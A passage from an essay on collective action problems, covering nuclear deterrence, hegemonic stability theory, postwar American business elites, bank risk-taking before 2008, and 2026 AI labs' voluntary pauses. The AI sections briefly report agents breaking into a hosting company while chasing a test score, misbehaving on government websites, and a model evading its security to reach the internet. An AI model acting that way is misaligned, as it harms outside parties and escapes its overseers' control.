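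Fear of war does even less to prevent mistakes. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He was right, but he could not be sure at the time. Everyone involved in these incidents knew how bad a nuclear war would be. The danger arose because leaders lacked information and did not fully control their subordinates and machines.

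So far no nuclear power has attacked another with nuclear weapons. That record is consistent with a safe system, but also with a dangerous one that has been moderately lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the first Soviet test, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one. The peace may not even be due to nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argues that after two world wars the great powers would have avoided a third one anyway.

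Mutual vulnerability also did not protect people whom the superpowers could harm without much risk of nuclear war. The two governments fought or armed others to fight in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, where millions died, and they tested bombs near people in the Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan who had no say. Each government had a strong interest in preventing nuclear war, but hardly any of these wars and tests seemed likely to cause one.

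The agreements have mostly lapsed, but the danger remains. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, which could still destroy both the United States and Russia many times over. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. China, which has several hundred warheads and is building more, has refused to negotiate limits while the United States and Russia have so many. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. A working shield would give Americans some of the protection that the 1972 treaty had denied them, but it would also give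 Russia and China a reason to build enough missiles to get through it.

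## Leading states and the international order

Trade and lending across borders depend on safe seas, open markets and someone who will lend in a crisis. Every trading country benefits from these conditions, but each would like another country to pay for them. According to *hegemonic stability theory*, a hegemon, meaning a state far more powerful than the rest, will pay for them alone if it is large enough to gain more from an orderly world economy than the order costs. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, credits this reasoning to Olson, who had argued that the large members of a group have the most reason to provide what everyone in it needs.

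Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (1987) describes how specialists have used hegemonic stability theory to explain two long periods of monetary order: the gold standard under Britain before 1914, and the Bretton Woods system under the United States, which lasted until 1971. The best-known evidence for the theory comes from the years between the two, when no country took charge.

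### The 1930s

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who had worked on American aid to Europe as a young official, set out the argument in *The World in Depression* (1973). In a passage quoted by Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, he blames the length and depth of the Depression on the absence of a country that would do three things:

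- keep its market open to goods that other countries were desperate to sell;
- lend abroad for long periods, and lend more when business was bad;
- provide cash in a financial crisis.

A longer version of the list, in MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger*, adds keeping exchange rates fairly stable and coordinating national economic policies.

*The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) describes how each of the three main functions failed. Kindleberger's summary in 1973 was that "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". In June 1930 the United States raised its tariffs with the Hawley-Smoot Act, over the protests of 1,028 economists, and more than forty countries retaliated. American lending abroad had already dried up once, when the stock-market boom that began in 1928 drew the money away and put pressure on Germany, Australia and Argentina. Lending recovered in early 1930,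 but by September foreigners were pulling money out of Germany and a new German bond issue in New York failed. In May 1931 a banking crisis broke out in Austria. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe, the United States and France did not step in, and the newly founded Bank for International Settlements was too small to manage alone. The panic spread to Germany, Britain and Japan and back to the United States.

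The United States' failure to act is a problem for the theory. In 1929 it already made about two-fifths of the world's manufactured goods, so if size were enough, it should have acted. Eichengreen and DeLong say that it did not yet realise that stability required it to. This may be right, but it means that a leader must understand its position as well as be large. The American stake may instead have been smaller than it looked. The United States exported only about 5 per cent of what it produced, so many of its politicians could reasonably think that foreign markets mattered little.

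The contrast with the years after 1945 doesn't settle the matter either, because Kindleberger himself attributed that period's better policies to American leadership, improved economic knowledge, or both. The British case is also less clear than the theory requires. Keohane noted that historians were starting to doubt whether Britain had dominated the nineteenth-century economy in any meaningful sense. When Barings, a large London bank, nearly failed in 1890, the Bank of England had to borrow gold from France and Russia.

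### When the leader's share falls

Suppose that an orderly trading system is worth $1,000 billion a year to the world and costs $450 billion a year to maintain, and that countries benefit in proportion to their share of world output. A leader that produces half of the world's output gains $500 billion and will pay the whole cost. If its share falls to a quarter, it gains only $250 billion and will stop paying, although the world then loses a net $550 billion a year. If the order can be scaled down, the leader will shrink it instead of abandoning it. By the reciprocal rule for Olson's kings, a leader with half of world output stops spending when the last dollar brings the world two dollars, and a leader with a quarter stops when it brings four.

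The United States produced about 27 per cent of world output in 1950, according to the economist Angus Maddison's estimates. It now produces about 15 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries, but about 26 per cent at market exchange rates. The theory includes no rule for choosing between these figures, so it gives only a rough idea of how far the American incentive has weakened.

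In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), the political scientist Duncan Snidal objected that order can survive the leader's decline, because a few states may be able to cooperate. Suppose that two other countries in the example produce 15 and 10 per cent of world output. Together with the former leader they gain $500 billion, so all three come out ahead if they divide the cost in proportion to their size. If any of them left, the other two would gain at most $400 billion and would stop paying, so each has a reason to stay. Snidal's models imply that a leader's decline can even make the world better off and spread the costs more fairly, because states that used to free-ride begin to contribute.

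He also distinguished benevolent leaders, who pay for the order themselves, from coercive ones, who make others pay. A leader with a quarter of world output might force the other countries to contribute $700 billion. They would still gain slightly, because the order is worth $750 billion to them. The leader would spend $450 billion on the order and keep the other $250 billion, on top of its own benefits from the order. This world would be as orderly as one with a benevolent leader, but nearly all the gain would go to the leader. A stable order is therefore not evidence that the strongest state treats others well.

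Other critics doubt that free trade is a public good or that a leader would want it, as Gowa notes in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*. Free trade may not be a public good, because a government can open its market to one country and close it to another. A leader that is a very large importer might prefer a moderate tariff, which can push down the prices that foreign sellers charge as long as other countries do not retaliate.

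### Institutions that outlast the leader

Keohane accepted that a dominant state had helped to build the postwar institutions, but argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that they could survive its decline. Governments that want to make a deal have to find partners, agree on terms and check that everyone complies. An institution such as a trade organisation makes much of this easier. Its rules define what counts as cheating, its reports show who has cheated, and a government that breaks one agreement knows that its partners will remember when it wants another. Maintaining an institution takes much less effort than building one, so states that could never have created one may still find it worth preserving.

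The record partly supports Keohane. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) outlived the fixed exchange rates it was supposed to oversee. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) appeals court stopped functioning in December 2019, after the United States had blocked new judges for years, but the WTO estimated in 2025 that about 72 per cent of world trade in goods still took place on its basic terms. However, Keohane's argument was mainly about a leader too weak to maintain the institutions, and the United States was still strong when it blocked the judges because it disliked the court's rulings.

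Some of Kindleberger's functions still depend on one country. INET's *Charles Kindleberger, the dollar system and financial crises* describes the Federal Reserve's swap lines, through which it lends dollars to foreign central banks, as a way to provide an international lender of last resort. In the crisis of 2007–09, the Federal Reserve opened these lines to fourteen central banks, although the American share of world output was much smaller than in 1950. It had a strong interest in doing so, because foreign banks short of dollars might have had to sell American assets in a panic. It also chose which countries to help, and turned down Iceland.

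### Why a victor might tie its own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry asked what a state should do when it has just won a great war and is unusually strong, but knows its advantage will shrink. It can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or offer them a bargain. In the bargain, it accepts rules that limit its use of power and gives the others a voice in decisions, and they agree to take part instead of resisting or forming alliances against it. The leader gives up some gains now for an order that will still favour it when it is weaker. Ikenberry thought democracies could make this offer more convincingly because foreigners can watch and lobby them and because their policies are hard to change suddenly.

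The Marshall Plan fits this description well. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, mostly as grants, at a cost of roughly 1 per cent of its national income a year. It asked the European governments to plan their recovery together, and let them discriminate against American goods in the meantime. It could have demanded much more from countries that were short of food and coal.

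The United States adopted the Marshall Plan at least partly out of fear of the Soviet Union. Congress passed it weeks after communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and American officials worried about the large communist parties in France and Italy. After the First World War, when there was no comparable rival in Europe, the United States had insisted that its allies repay their war debts. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, Walt (2026) argues that the United States treated its close allies generously during the Cold War because American leaders thought they needed those allies to prosper in order to contain the Soviet Union. If so, the United States showed restraint because it needed strong allies, and not only because it was a victor that expected its power to decline.

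The institutions bound the United States less than its partners. It began with about a third of the votes in the IMF and now has about 16 per cent, which is still enough to block major decisions because they require 85 per cent. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956, the United States kept Britain from borrowing from the IMF until the British agreed to withdraw. In 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, without consulting the allies. The United States generally cooperated, but it made these exceptions when the rules had begun to hurt its interests.

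Countries outside the core of the order fared much worse. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) helped to overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Berger, Easterly, Nunn and Satyanath (2013), cited in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), found that CIA interventions in the Cold War led the countries concerned to buy more American goods. The increase was greatest in goods that American firms were relatively bad at producing, so it probably reflected political influence rather than better commercial contacts. The trade rules were also uneven. They lowered tariffs on the manufactured goods that rich countries sold to one another, but for decades let those countries protect their markets for farm goods and textiles, which poorer countries most needed to export.

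South Korea and Taiwan did better. Neither was rich or democratic at the time, but both were close to communist rivals, and both received large amounts of American aid and easy access to the American market. The United States was generous mostly to countries whose strength it needed, and a poor country far from the front lines of the Cold War could expect little help.

### How a leader gains from threats

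Clayton and his co-authors built a mathematical model of a self-restraining leader. In its simplest form, one country controls a payment system that banks around the world use. Other governments first decide how far their banks may rely on it. The leader then demands something from each foreign bank, such as a fee or a concession, in return for continued access.

If a bank earns *V* with access and *V°* without it, it will accept any demand *T* up to the difference, so a leader that wants as much as possible sets

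*T = V − V°*

The leader can raise this amount by improving its own system, which increases *V*. In the model, the leader encourages foreign banks to use its system according to the same formula as a planner who cared about the whole world, because the system is worth more to each user when more people use it. But the leader also gains when *V°* falls, so it discourages banks from using domestic alternatives, which stay small and inefficient as a result.

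Suppose a country's banks earn 100 with the leader's system and 60 with a neglected domestic one. The leader can then demand 40. The government anticipates this demand and bars its banks from the leader's system. The domestic system improves once all the banks use it, and they earn 70.

| | Country's banks keep | Leader collects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's system, no limit on demands | 60 | 40 | 100 |
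| Domestic system only | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Leader's system, demands limited to 10% | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The country is better off leaving, but leaving destroys 30 of the value. Its departure also makes the leader's system less useful to everyone who remains, which gives them another reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In their basic model, every country ends up relying entirely on its own system, which they describe as an extreme case. Their more general model predicts only a tendency in that direction.

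If the leader can commit to taking no more than a tenth of what the banks earn, as in the last row, the country stays and the leader gets 10 instead of nothing. In this example, any limit below 30 per cent would keep the country in. Clayton and colleagues prove that a low enough limit leaves both sides better off than fragmentation does. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) apply the result to the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO. They regard these institutions as instruments of American power because the promise of restraint kept other countries in the system.

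This depends on the leader being able to keep its promise, because it would gain by raising its demand from 10 to 40 once the banks rely on its system. The model assumes the promise is binding, but no court can make the United States obey the WTO. A real leader has to rely on its reputation, so it will restrain itself only if it values the future enough, like the kings in Grossman and Noh who promised moderate taxes. The model also has only one leader, so countries cannot turn to a rival. In a companion paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) add that threats can also be useful, because a leader that can punish cheats in many markets at once may make deals possible between parties who would otherwise not trust each other.

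### Why small alternatives matter

A leader's power falls quickly once its customers have even a small alternative. In the type of production function that Clayton and colleagues use, a country that loses a supplier providing a share *s* of an input sees the cost of that input multiplied by

*(1 − s)^(−1/(η − 1))*

where *η* says how easily buyers can substitute one supplier for another. If *η* is 3, a value chosen for illustration, losing a supplier with 95 per cent of the market multiplies the cost by 4.5. At 85 per cent it multiplies the cost by 2.6, and at 50 per cent by 1.4. The first ten points of diversification therefore protect the country more than the next thirty-five.

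Russia appears to have benefited from relying less on the United States and its allies for financial services before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues estimate that it had reduced the share of its imported financial services that this coalition controlled from 94 to 84 per cent. By their measure, this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, which they think helped to soften the sanctions. Russia's continued oil sales to China and India also helped. The estimate still suggests that even a small rival payment system could weaken a leading state's power. Clayton and colleagues argue that a Chinese alternative with a tenth of the market would let a medium-sized country resist much of the coalition's pressure.

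### The argument over American leadership

In April 2025, after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, the chairman of his Council of Economic Advisers gave the administration's reasons in *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks* (Miran, 2025). Miran said that the United States supplied two global public goods, military protection and the dollar, and that other countries did not pay enough for them. He argued that foreign demand for dollars kept the currency too strong, which made American goods expensive abroad and helped shrink the manufacturing workforce by more than a third from its peak. He said other countries could contribute by accepting tariffs without retaliating, opening their markets, spending more on defence and buying American weapons, or building factories in the United States. They could also "simply write checks to Treasury". He presented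 this as a way to save the international order, since a country without industry could not defend anyone. IPS's *Trump wants world to subsidise US empire* (2025), a commentary from Kuala Lumpur, interpreted his proposal as a demand that other nations pay for an American empire.

The complaint about defence is well supported. In 1966 Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser predicted that the largest member of an alliance would pay more than its share, because smaller members could count on it to act anyway. In 2014 only three members of NATO met its target of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence. In June 2025 the members agreed to aim for 5 per cent by 2035. Trump's pressure probably helped, but Walt points out that spending was rising before Trump's re-election and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was at least as important.

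American officials also made the complaint in private. In March 2025 they discussed bombing the Houthis, who were attacking ships in the Red Sea from Yemen, in a group chat to which they had accidentally added a journalist. Vice President JD Vance objected that only 3 per cent of American trade went through the Suez Canal, compared with 40 per cent of Europe's. Another participant, apparently the White House adviser Stephen Miller, wrote that the United States should get some economic gain in return for reopening the route. The bombing went ahead. These officials believed that their country had only a small stake in safe shipping there, but they still acted to protect it and wanted others to pay.

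The financial half of Miran's case is weaker. He acknowledged that foreign demand for dollars lets the United States borrow cheaply, so Americans share the benefit as well as bearing the cost. Manufacturing employment has also fallen in most other rich countries. Tariffs share the burden only if foreigners pay them. Miran said that China had paid for the 2018–19 tariffs through a weaker currency, but the economists Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that American buyers bore nearly the whole cost of the 2018 tariffs. In the second quarter of 2025, about 60 per cent of the American firms in Clayton and colleagues' data expected future tariffs to hurt them, compared with 10 to 15 per cent at the height of the earlier trade war.

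Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, calls Trump's strategy "predatory hegemony". He means that the United States tries to gain more than its partner from every deal, and prefers a deal that hurts the partner to one that helps both but helps the partner more. Great powers, he argues, ordinarily act in a predatory way mainly toward rivals. Some of his examples are hard to explain as burden-sharing. In July 2025 Trump imposed a 40 per cent tariff on Brazil to try to get its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, pardoned, although the United States sold more goods to Brazil than it bought. Trump also threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his wish to annex Greenland. In October his Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line. Kindleberger had wanted a leading state to lend in a crisis, but Walt attributes this loan to the Argentine president's open admiration for Trump.

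Most allies gave in at first. The European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal in July 2025, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine, and Japan and South Korea promised large investments in return for lower tariffs. Many then looked for alternatives, much as the model of coercion predicts:

- Canada set a goal of doubling its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade, and Carney visited Beijing in January 2026 to repair relations.
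- The European Union signed trade agreements with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur, and was close to one with India.
- India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, flew to a summit in China shortly after Trump raised the tariff on Indian goods to 50 per cent.

It is too early to say how much these moves will reduce American power. The European Union had been negotiating with Mercosur since 1999, and Canada still sent about three-quarters of its exports to the United States in 2024. But countries can now turn to other trading partners more easily than they once could. By Walt's figures, the American share of world goods exports has fallen from 16 per cent in 1950 to 8 per cent, while China's has risen from less than 1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

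Walt accepts that the strategy may work for a time, but expects it to leave Americans poorer and less secure in the long run. Defenders can answer that the old restraint had drawbacks too, and that allies increased their contributions only under pressure. The two sides disagree partly about how quickly other countries can find substitutes. Concessions arrive within months, but new supply chains, payment systems and armies take years to build. If Walt is right, most of the losses will come after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

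## When several powerful actors compete

Kindleberger wanted one country large enough to pay for an orderly world economy by itself, but most powerful actors have rivals of roughly their own size. When a handful of banks or manufacturers own most of an industry, they face a collective action problem in keeping it safe.

Suppose five equal firms share a market, and each can save $30 million a year by skipping a safety measure. Each firm that skips it causes accidents that cost the industry $100 million in lost customers, split equally among the five. A firm that skips the measure therefore saves $30 million but bears only $20 million of the damage it causes.

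| Other firms that skip the measure | This firm's result if it takes the measure ($ million) | Its result if it skips the measure ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +10 |
| 2 | −40 | −30 |
| 4 | −80 | −70 |

Each firm is $10 million better off if it skips the measure, whatever the others do. But if all five skip it, each ends up $70 million worse off than if all had taken it. Someone who owned all five, or a universal owner with equal holdings in each, would want every firm to take the measure.

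A government can solve the problem by fining any firm that skips the measure more than $10 million. The firms may also solve it themselves, if each promises to be careful for as long as the others are. A firm that broke this promise would gain $10 million once and lose $70 million every year afterward. The condition that applied to the king and his merchants applies here too, so a firm will keep its promise if its discount factor is at least one eighth. Even a fairly impatient firm would therefore cooperate. But the firms must be able to see who has cheated, and they may not know what happens inside one another's laboratories.

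An agreement among the five protects outsiders only if harming them also harms the firms. Suppose skipping the measure saved a firm $120 million and did $400 million of damage to people living nearby. The group would gain $20 million each time a firm skipped it, so the five would agree to skip it and might cooperate to stop anyone from making them take it.

### American business leaders after 1945

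From the 1940s to the early 1970s, the heads of many large American companies supported policies that limited their own power. In *Power without Efficacy*, the sociologist Mizruchi (2007) describes how they accepted government regulation and unions, cautiously supported civil rights, and sometimes backed higher taxes to pay for social programmes. One of their main organisations was the Committee for Economic Development (CED), which business leaders founded in 1942 because they feared the Depression would return after the war. In 1971 the CED published a statement in favour of "enlightened self-interest", arguing that companies do well when society does. It also warned that voluntary efforts by companies would not be enough, and called for a partnership with government.

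Mizruchi attributes these leaders' moderation to pressure from the state, the unions and the large banks, rather than to unusual kindness. Most of them, he writes, would have liked to pay less tax and have no unions at all. The government regulated companies, and its spending helped people buy what they made. Unions represented workers across whole industries, which kept prices fairly stable and prevented destructive competition. Much like the fine in the example, this put similar costs on every competitor.

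The banks lent to every industry, so they cared about the economy as a whole, and they could discipline executives who behaved erratically. One of Mizruchi's examples, the financier Saul Steinberg, is doubtful because Steinberg had tried to take over Chemical Bank in 1969, which gave the bankers a more direct reason to stop him.

In a 2021 Niskanen Center interview, *The Role of the Corporate Elite in Politics, with Mark Mizruchi*, Mizruchi gave more weight to values. He said these business leaders felt a responsibility to the larger society, though he was not sure where it came from. In the 1970s he had thought of them as villains, but he thought much better of them after seeing their successors.

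The arrangement broke down in the 1970s, when inflation, foreign competition and the energy crisis of 1973 cut into profits. Business leaders formed the Business Roundtable, which included no academics or union leaders and openly represented business. Companies defeated a labour bill that the unions had expected to pass, and in 1978 they blocked the creation of a national consumer protection agency. Union membership fell from 35 per cent of the workforce in the mid-1950s to below 12 per cent by the turn of the century. The banks lost influence in the 1980s, and a wave of takeovers made executives concentrate on the short-term performance of their own firms.

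Mizruchi concludes that business leaders became individually more powerful but could no longer act together, even in their own interest. They had needed to organise against the state and the unions, and after they won they no longer had to. Other research shows that their personal connections also weakened. In 2000, 62 large American companies shared directors with more than 20 others, and by 2010 only one did.

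### Domhoff's objections

Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, disputes both parts of this account. He denies that business ever made peace with the unions. In 1933 moderate business leaders had themselves suggested a national board to settle labour disputes, but they turned against the reform when Senator Robert Wagner proposed letting a union represent all the workers in a workplace if a majority voted for it. After Congress passed Wagner's bill in 1935, they challenged it in court and lost. Many corporations hired spies to infiltrate unions, and some stockpiled guns and dynamite.

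The same moderates helped design the pensions and unemployment insurance in the Social Security Act of 1935. They supported benefits for workers, but not a law that would give workers more power over them. Hamburg's merchants had made a similar choice when they kept the water filters running and weakened the workers' vote.

Domhoff thinks that corporations stayed just as hostile after the war. They supported an alliance of Southern Democrats and Republicans in Congress that blocked most social legislation. His evidence is hard to reconcile with an elite that had accepted unions, but it conflicts less with Mizruchi's argument that outside pressure produced the moderation. Union membership grew from 3.1 million in 1934 to 8.8 million in 1939. Employers who wanted to destroy the unions but could not had to bargain with them. In 1950, for example, the United Auto Workers agreed not to strike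 for five years, in a deal known as the Treaty of Detroit.

The two sociologists disagree more sharply about the years since 1980. Domhoff argues that business leaders are at least as united as before, because they got most of what they wanted, including weaker unions, lower taxes and freer trade. Andrew Collins has since made three empirical claims to support this view. In his reply, *Fractured?*, Mizruchi says that Collins misunderstood the evidence for fragmentation and that each of Collins's examples has flaws. According to the reply's full title, the elite may have reorganised itself but is unlikely to be unified.

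Part of this disagreement may be about what business leaders were trying to do. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent, as big companies had long wanted. In 2013 the US Chamber of Commerce urged Congress to keep the government open, but House Republicans let it shut down anyway. A company gives up nothing by asking for a tax cut. If it had resisted the party that most companies usually support, it might have lost political friends, and all the other companies would have shared the benefit. So business leaders can be united when they want something from society and divided when they would have to make sacrifices to maintain it.

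### Bankers before 2008

Banks had once restrained other companies, according to Mizruchi, but by the 2000s they badly needed restraint themselves. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, had trusted bankers' self-interest to keep them careful. On 23 October 2008, five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, he told a congressional committee that he was "in a state of shocked disbelief" because lenders had failed to protect their own shareholders. Greenspan had not expected bankers to look after the public for its own sake, but their self-interest had not even led them to keep their own banks in business.

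One explanation is that the people in charge could take their money out in time. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann looked at the top five executives at each of two failed banks. Between 2000 and 2008, cash bonuses and share sales together brought the five at Bear Stearns about $1.4 billion and the five at Lehman about $1 billion. The executives also lost a great deal on the shares they still held, but far less than they had made.

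Exit is only part of the problem. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) studied nearly a hundred American banks and found no sign that those whose chief executives had larger personal stakes did better. If anything, the banks whose chiefs had interests closest to those of shareholders did worse. Most of these chiefs kept their shares as the crisis approached, and they lost about $30 million each on average.

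Bank shareholders can profit from risks that are bad for the financial system as a whole. Suppose a bank has $3 of its shareholders' money for every $97 it has borrowed, roughly the proportions at Bear Stearns and Lehman. It can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $4 or losing $10. The shareholders gain $4 if the bet succeeds and lose only their $3 if it fails, so on average they gain 50 cents. The bank's lenders lose the other $7, or taxpayers do if the government rescues the bank. The bet loses $3 on average when everyone's gains and losses are counted, but a chief executive who owns a lot of shares has more reason to make it than one who owns none.

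This may explain what Fahlenbrach and Stulz found, although it doesn't prove that the bankers reasoned this way. Bank chief executives who knew how dangerous the bets were would have had a good reason to sell their shares, but most didn't sell.

Competition gave banks another reason to take risks. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* in July 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He later told the official inquiry into the crisis that a bank could not withdraw from risky lending alone, because its staff would leave. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary at the time, wrote in *On the Brink* (2010) that Prince had asked at a dinner in June 2007 whether regulators could order the banks to take fewer risks. Such an order would have served the same purpose as the fine in the five-firm example. The government did not act, and in 2008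 it had to put $45 billion into Citigroup.

Prince's account is also a convenient excuse, because banks had a choice despite the pressure. JPMorgan Chase stayed out of much of the riskiest mortgage business and came through the crisis stronger than its rivals.

Canada's experience suggests that an outside limit on borrowing might have helped. Its regulator generally kept a bank's assets to about 20 times its capital, whereas Lehman's had reached about 31 times by the end of 2007. No Canadian bank failed or needed the government to buy its shares, though the government did buy C$69 billion of insured mortgages from the banks so they could keep lending. Canadian banks also relied more on ordinary deposits and kept more of their mortgages instead of selling them, so the limit was probably only part of the reason.

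### AI developers and the race

By 2026, the companies developing the most advanced AI were describing their position much as Prince had described his. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced his company to pause model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

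Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had already changed its position because of competition. It had once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

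A company may have a respectable reason for such a condition. In the five-firm example, each careless firm adds to the damage, so one firm's care always does some good. The danger from AI may be different, because one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose the $100 million of damage happens only once, whether one firm skips the measure or all five do, and skipping it saves a firm $15 million. If the other four firms are careful, the fifth would lose $5 million by skipping it. If one of them is careless, the damage happens anyway, and a careful firm gives up $15 million without preventing it. Each firm will therefore take the measure if it trusts all the others to do so, and skip it otherwise.

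Firms in this position need reliable information about one another, but nobody has to punish them. In a prisoner's dilemma, information is not enough, because a firm would cheat even if it knew the others were careful. AI companies' public statements cannot show which case they are in, since a company would like its rivals to slow down in either case.

In late July, OpenAI researchers and others signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress across the industry and asking the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). One of the signers, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. In mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, still found no formal agreement to slow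 down.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did alone

OpenAI stopped training again in September. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, the pause came a few hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the pause to a model that had got around its security and reached the internet. In both accounts, OpenAI acted after its own systems had misbehaved. At the time, it faced pressure from politicians and had an obvious interest in preventing another incident. It did not wait for its rivals to stop, and it later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost".

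Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and committed his company to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether it was following its own safety rules. OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

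Amodei thinks that a careful company can lead others to be more careful, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise about evaluators is some evidence for this, although the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI other reasons to make it.

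The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, competition makes the evaluators necessary but also gives the companies a reason to withhold information from them.

Anthropic took its most costly step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, from November until at least January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic needed the time to protect its models from theft and improve their behaviour. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eleven days before the announcement, the company had raised $81.3 billion in its first public sale of shares,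 according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so it had many new shareholders who might object.

This is better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, but the sacrifice was limited. Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects would continue and make up for part of the delay. Anthropic was one of the industry's leaders by then, and a company three months ahead of its rivals can wait six weeks and still be ahead. Better security protected Anthropic's own property as well as the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

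### What they made conditional on others

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art before using that model to help improve future ones. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from designing better versions of themselves before people have had time to study them. But he thinks the law should require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much of that caution Anthropic is ready to exercise alone.

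He argues that a law is needed because voluntary rules are not enough when one company that ignores them could endanger the public. His September plan left common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress to agreements among companies, with help from governments.

OpenAI published its own proposals, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In them, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI wants these standards to be shared so that cautious companies do not lose out. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether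 its rivals followed comparable rules.

OpenAI made two unconditional commitments. It will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which gives rivals some of the information they lack. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. The second commitment hasn't required the company to sacrifice anything so far, and outsiders have no obvious way to tell when it would have to act on it.

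Even companies that want to slow down together may not be allowed to. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a joint pause. Felstead (2025) also wrote in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust lawsuits may discourage even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. There is a good reason for the law, though, since five companies that agreed to slow down could also use the agreement to raise prices or keep out newcomers. And even a safe industry could bring about the intelligence curse, since its owners might stop needing other people's work.

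*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to stop together when tests reveal a dangerous ability:

- each decides for itself, under pressure from the public;
- they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions;
- they all use the same auditor, and all pause if any model fails its tests;
- the law requires them to run the tests and to pause.

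By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had done only the first of these, and they were asking for something close to the last.

### What the American government added

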